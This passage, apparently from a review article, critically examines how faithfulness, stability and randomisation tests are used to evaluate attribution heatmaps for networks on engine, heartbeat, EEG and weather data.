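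IG and occlusion also have an advantage in this test because both represent a missing input as zero, and the test deletes inputs by setting them to zero. This may matter more on the two C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions. On those subsets, using 20 engines from each, deleting the top 20% changed the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles for occlusion and by 42 and 35 for IG. Nguyen and colleagues standardise each sensor over all the training data, so a zero may lie between the typical readings of the six conditions and match none of them. Some of the larger changes could therefore come from unfamiliar inputs.

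### Noise and retraining

The noise test adds random noise to the standardised readings, with a standard deviation of 0.05, or a twentieth of each sensor's spread in training. All three methods scored about 0.98, including attention, which did poorly on deletion. A heatmap that always highlighted the last ten cycles would score a perfect 1. A high score therefore shows that a heatmap doesn't change erratically from one measurement to the next, but it isn't evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

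Composite scores can hide this. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, score networks that remove eye, muscle and movement artefacts from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their explanation score is the average of four parts:

- how well the map matches the artefact in time
- how well the network's sensitivity to frequency bands matches the artefact's spectrum
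- how much more the output changes when the top-scoring samples are deleted than when random ones are
- how stable the map is under slight noise

Only the deletion part tests whether the map identifies what the network used. The frequency part does not involve the map. An explanation could get zero for deletion and still score up to 0.75 overall.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM from a different random start and compared its maps with those of the first on the same 40 engines. The correlations of 0.63 and 0.56 could mean that the methods are unreliable or that the two networks use different sensors, so this comparison doesn't directly test faithfulness. For example, if two thermometers always agree, each network may rely on a different one, and faithful maps would then rank the thermometers in opposite orders.

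The correlations could also be misleadingly high. IG scores partly depend on the size of the readings, which are the same for both networks, so part of the agreement may come from the engine data rather than from anything the networks learned. Comparing the maps of two untrained LSTMs would show how large that part is.

Whatever its cause, the moderate agreement matters to a maintenance engineer because a report that names the exhaust temperature describes only one trained network, and the next retrained version may point to a different sensor. Nguyen and colleagues suggest attaching the seed agreement and a deletion curve to every such report. They warn against treating a heatmap as a diagnosis if deleting its top 20% barely changes the prediction. The warning is sensible, though redundant sensors can also keep the prediction from changing.

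### A faithfulness score that follows confidence

Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, compared two ways of showing heartbeats to an image network trained to detect a long QT interval. The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover, and a long one can precede a dangerous rhythm. One network received an ordinary black trace, and the other received the same trace with the area under the QT interval filled in colours that reflect the risk. Both were ResNet-18 networks pretrained on photographs and then trained on recordings from 22 healthy volunteers.

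The networks were tested on people with epilepsy from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of the 873 participants at the first visit, 17 were at risk, and their recordings contributed 125 heartbeats. The colour network flagged 85 of these beats and the black-trace network flagged 23. This gap is unsurprising because the colours come from the same clinical chart that defines the risk labels.

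Hutchinson and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the regions that each map highlighted and recording how far the predicted risk fell. All eight attribution methods scored higher on the colour network. With occlusion, the median score was 0.82 for colour and −0.63 for the black trace. These results may not mean that colour makes explanations more faithful.

Their further analysis shows why this would be wrong. Within the colour network, the faithfulness score had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted risk, depending on the method. A predicted risk of 0.9 can fall by up to 0.9, but a predicted risk of 0.1 can fall by at most 0.1, however good the map is. The colour network predicted a high risk for more of the at-risk beats, so its maps could score higher. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, its maps no longer scored higher, and for IG, plain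 gradients and GradientSHAP they scored lower.

The finding also applies to data other than heartbeats. Comparing heatmaps from two networks by the drop in output may favor the more confident network, regardless of how good its heatmaps are, unless the predictions are matched first. Comparing two attribution methods on the same network and the same beats avoids this particular problem.

The advantages in stability and localisation mostly held on the 20 shared beats. Localisation measures how much of the heatmap falls on the QT region. But the colour fill also covers that region, and some attribution methods partly copy their input. Guided Backpropagation, the best-known example, had one of the highest localisation scores, 0.90 with colour and 0.81 without. Hutchinson and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with random weights, so the gain may partly reflect where the colour is rather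 than what the network learned.

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a method can score high on stability and low on faithfulness, or the reverse. On the colour network at the first visit, Grad-CAM scored 0.999 for stability and 0.003 for faithfulness, while LRP scored 0.006 and 0.517. They blame Grad-CAM's failure on enlarging a coarse map to fit a thin trace. The same pattern appeared at a second visit, but that visit included only seven at-risk participants, and it is not an independent replication because most participants had also attended the first.

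### What a correlation of −0.038 rules out

Hospitals also keep old heart recordings as printed or scanned pictures. In *X-Beat*, Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to sort 928 such images into four classes, including normal heartbeats and heart attacks. It classified 171 of 186 test images correctly. Its Grad-CAM maps had an average correlation of −0.038 with those of a randomly initialised ResNet-50. The area shared by the top fifths of the two maps, divided by their combined area, was 0.139. Two random selections of that size would give about 0.11, so the maps were almost unrelated.

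The near-zero correlation shows that the Grad-CAM map depends on the network's weights, not only on its design and the image. It does not show that the highlighted parts of the trace mattered, since two samples of noise would also have a correlation near zero.

The difference from a fully random network's maps also doesn't show that the trained network's map depends on anything it learned about hearts. Tahsin and colleagues started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its classifier and the last 35% of its parameters. A network with the photograph weights and an untrained classifier might also produce maps unlike those of a fully random network. Comparing the trained network's maps with maps from that network, or from one trained on shuffled labels, would better test whether they depend on what it learned from the heart recordings.

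Another check by Tahsin and colleagues counts against the conclusion that the network focuses on the waveform. Masking the centre of the image, where most of the trace lies, lowered the network's confidence by 0.599 on average. Masking the borders lowered it by almost as much, 0.559, even though the researchers had already cropped away the empty margins. Average confidence was about 0.74 before masking, so both masks brought it below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four classes. The network may rely on the borders, or any large mask may make the image too unfamiliar. The researchers acknowledge that the wider image may contribute.

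There is also some doubt about which network they checked. Their table of classifications contains 15 errors, but their analysis of confidence counts 27.

### A hurricane forecast

The most carefully controlled of these checks comes from weather forecasting. *GNN-VIEW* is a browser tool for inspecting graph networks that forecast weather and oceans. Its example network, which follows the design of Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast, predicts the weather six hours ahead from two earlier states of the atmosphere. Together, these states contain about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields. A field is one variable, such as temperature at a given pressure level, at one input time.

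The tool's developers explained two forecasts for a point near Hurricane Laura in August 2020. The temperature forecast was accurate, and its IG map centred on recent temperatures around the point. The rainfall forecast was poor, and its attribution was spread over many fields, led by temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) higher in the atmosphere. Moisture and wind, which physically drive rain, received little attribution.

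The randomisation test scrambled all the weights with five different seeds. It compared the trained network's map with each random network's map, and the random networks' maps with one another. The second comparison gives a baseline for the similarity that comes from the graph and the network's design alone. The trained network's map was always less similar to the random maps than they were to one another, so training had moved the map away from a pattern that the untrained networks shared. The map's spatial pattern also had almost no correlation with the input, so IG was not simply reproducing the weather data.

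The deletion test replaced inputs with their training averages and measured the change in the forecast. It compared the IG order with random orders and with an order based on the size of the input values, because IG can rank a field high just for having extreme values. For Laura, the IG ranking of fields overlapped somewhat with the ranking by size, so the developers removed each of the 166 fields one at a time and correlated the effect with the field's share of the attribution. IG predicted the effects better than input size did.

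The developers repeated both tests on 50 random forecasts and 50 of the network's worst, with similar results. Input times gradient also did well, which supports its use in the tool as a faster option. Integrated gradients (IG) uses only four points along its path by default, and for the worst forecasts it recovered a median of 96% of the change in output. The gap was much larger for some forecasts, so the developers suggest eight points for users with a graphics processor.

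These tests justify some trust in the ranking of fields for this network, but they never delete one important input, the latest value of the predicted variable at the target point, which a skip connection copies directly into the forecast. The developers had good reason to leave it out, because any ranking that put this value first would look faithful. But the result then depends on how well IG ranks the other inputs. The test also represents a missing input the same way IG does, and blanking a whole field produces a physically impossible atmosphere. The random deletion orders are subject to the same distortion, so comparing IG with them is fairer than using the raw drop in output.

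Even a faithful map would not explain why the rainfall forecast failed. The developers hypothesize that the network relies on large-scale circulation patterns because its grid is coarse. One way to start testing this would be to change the moisture near the storm and rerun the forecast.

### Nine methods across different sensors

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested a broader range of signals, including engine noise, household electricity use, hand movements and pedestrian counts. They trained two types of convolutional network on six public data sets and applied nine attribution methods. No method did well on every measure. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP often changed little after randomisation, while those from plain gradients and IG changed substantially.

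Their faithfulness results depended on how they deleted readings. Grad-CAM did best when they replaced the highest-scoring readings with averages, but comparatively poorly when they replaced one continuous stretch around the peak of the map. On one engine data set, faithfulness scores also differed clearly between networks trained with different techniques to reduce overfitting, even though the networks' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other.

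They also included a random map as a control. On FordB, another engine data set, it scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which they considered high enough to cast doubt on the real methods' scores. The random map also did well on the randomisation check, as random maps usually do.

One practical test used recordings from motion and magnetic sensors on an electric screwdriver, and the networks had to label every moment with the current activity. Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network matched the labelled segments almost perfectly. None of the applicable methods gave satisfactory maps for an LSTM that reads the recording in both directions. Poor training is not a good explanation, because the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network (85% against 83%). However, the measure compares maps with labels, and an LSTM can use readings from well before or after the segment it is labelling,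 so some of its maps may have been faithful and still scored badly. The measure also favours Grad-CAM, because its smooth maps naturally fill long segments.

The journal version, *Don’t get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025), limits its recommendations to convolutional networks and again finds no consistently best method.

### Brain recordings

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) show how much the result can depend on the network. They tested attribution methods on five large networks, pretrained on EEG and then adapted to separate normal from abnormal hospital recordings. For each method, they replaced one electrode channel at a time with its average value and compared the resulting drop in output with the channel's attribution score. The table gives the rank correlations.

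| Network | IG, normal | IG, abnormal | Occlusion, normal | Occlusion, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| EEGMamba | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LaBraM | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| EEGPT | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BIOT | −0.35 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 0.76 |

Validating IG on CBraMod would give an engineer no grounds for trusting it on BIOT. The −0.41 for occlusion is especially surprising because occlusion and the test both measure the effect of masking part of the signal. This may be because the occlusion scores combine the effects of masking short pieces of a channel, while the test masks the whole channel at once. The two can differ greatly if the pieces are redundant.

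These correlations describe attribution scores averaged over many samples, not single heatmaps, and the samples appear to come from one person per class. Ma and Wang also included only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.7. Faithfulness closely followed confidence in the heartbeat study, so the results may be worse for uncertain predictions, where a doctor would most want an explanation.

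Their test along the time axis is much less informative because, for three of the networks, it divides each recording into only five pieces. SHAP reached a perfect correlation of 1 on EEGMamba, which Ma and Wang mark as significant at the 0.001 level. But five pieces have only 120 possible orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly about once in 120 attempts. Trying six methods on each network also made at least one chance match more likely.

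Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) used simulated EEG data in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, because nobody knows exactly which brain activity a network uses in a real recording. They planted signals with a known time, frequency or source in the brain, added realistic noise, and trained convolutional networks to tell the classes apart. They then tested twelve explanation methods against the planted signals and repeated the maps with random weights and with shuffled labels.

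DeepLIFT did best overall, closely followed by LRP and input times gradient. Grad-CAM's maps changed under randomisation, as they should, and located the relevant channels well when the signal was strong, but they were imprecise in time. Many EEG networks mix the channels in an early layer, and Grad-CAM then can't tell them apart, as in the Wolff-Parkinson-White study. Plain gradients, the most common choice in the reviewed EEG papers, often found the planted signal but gave very similar maps after randomisation. This similarity may come partly from the task, because a network trained on shuffled labels may still respond to the planted signal, which is one of the few regular features in the data.

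This ranking conflicts with that of Löffler and colleagues. Both studies found that Guided Backpropagation heatmaps changed too little under randomisation. However, plain gradients passed on the public sensor data and failed on simulated EEG, while LRP did the reverse. The studies used different networks, signals and similarity measures, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. A pass on one type of sensor is therefore weak support for using a method on another.
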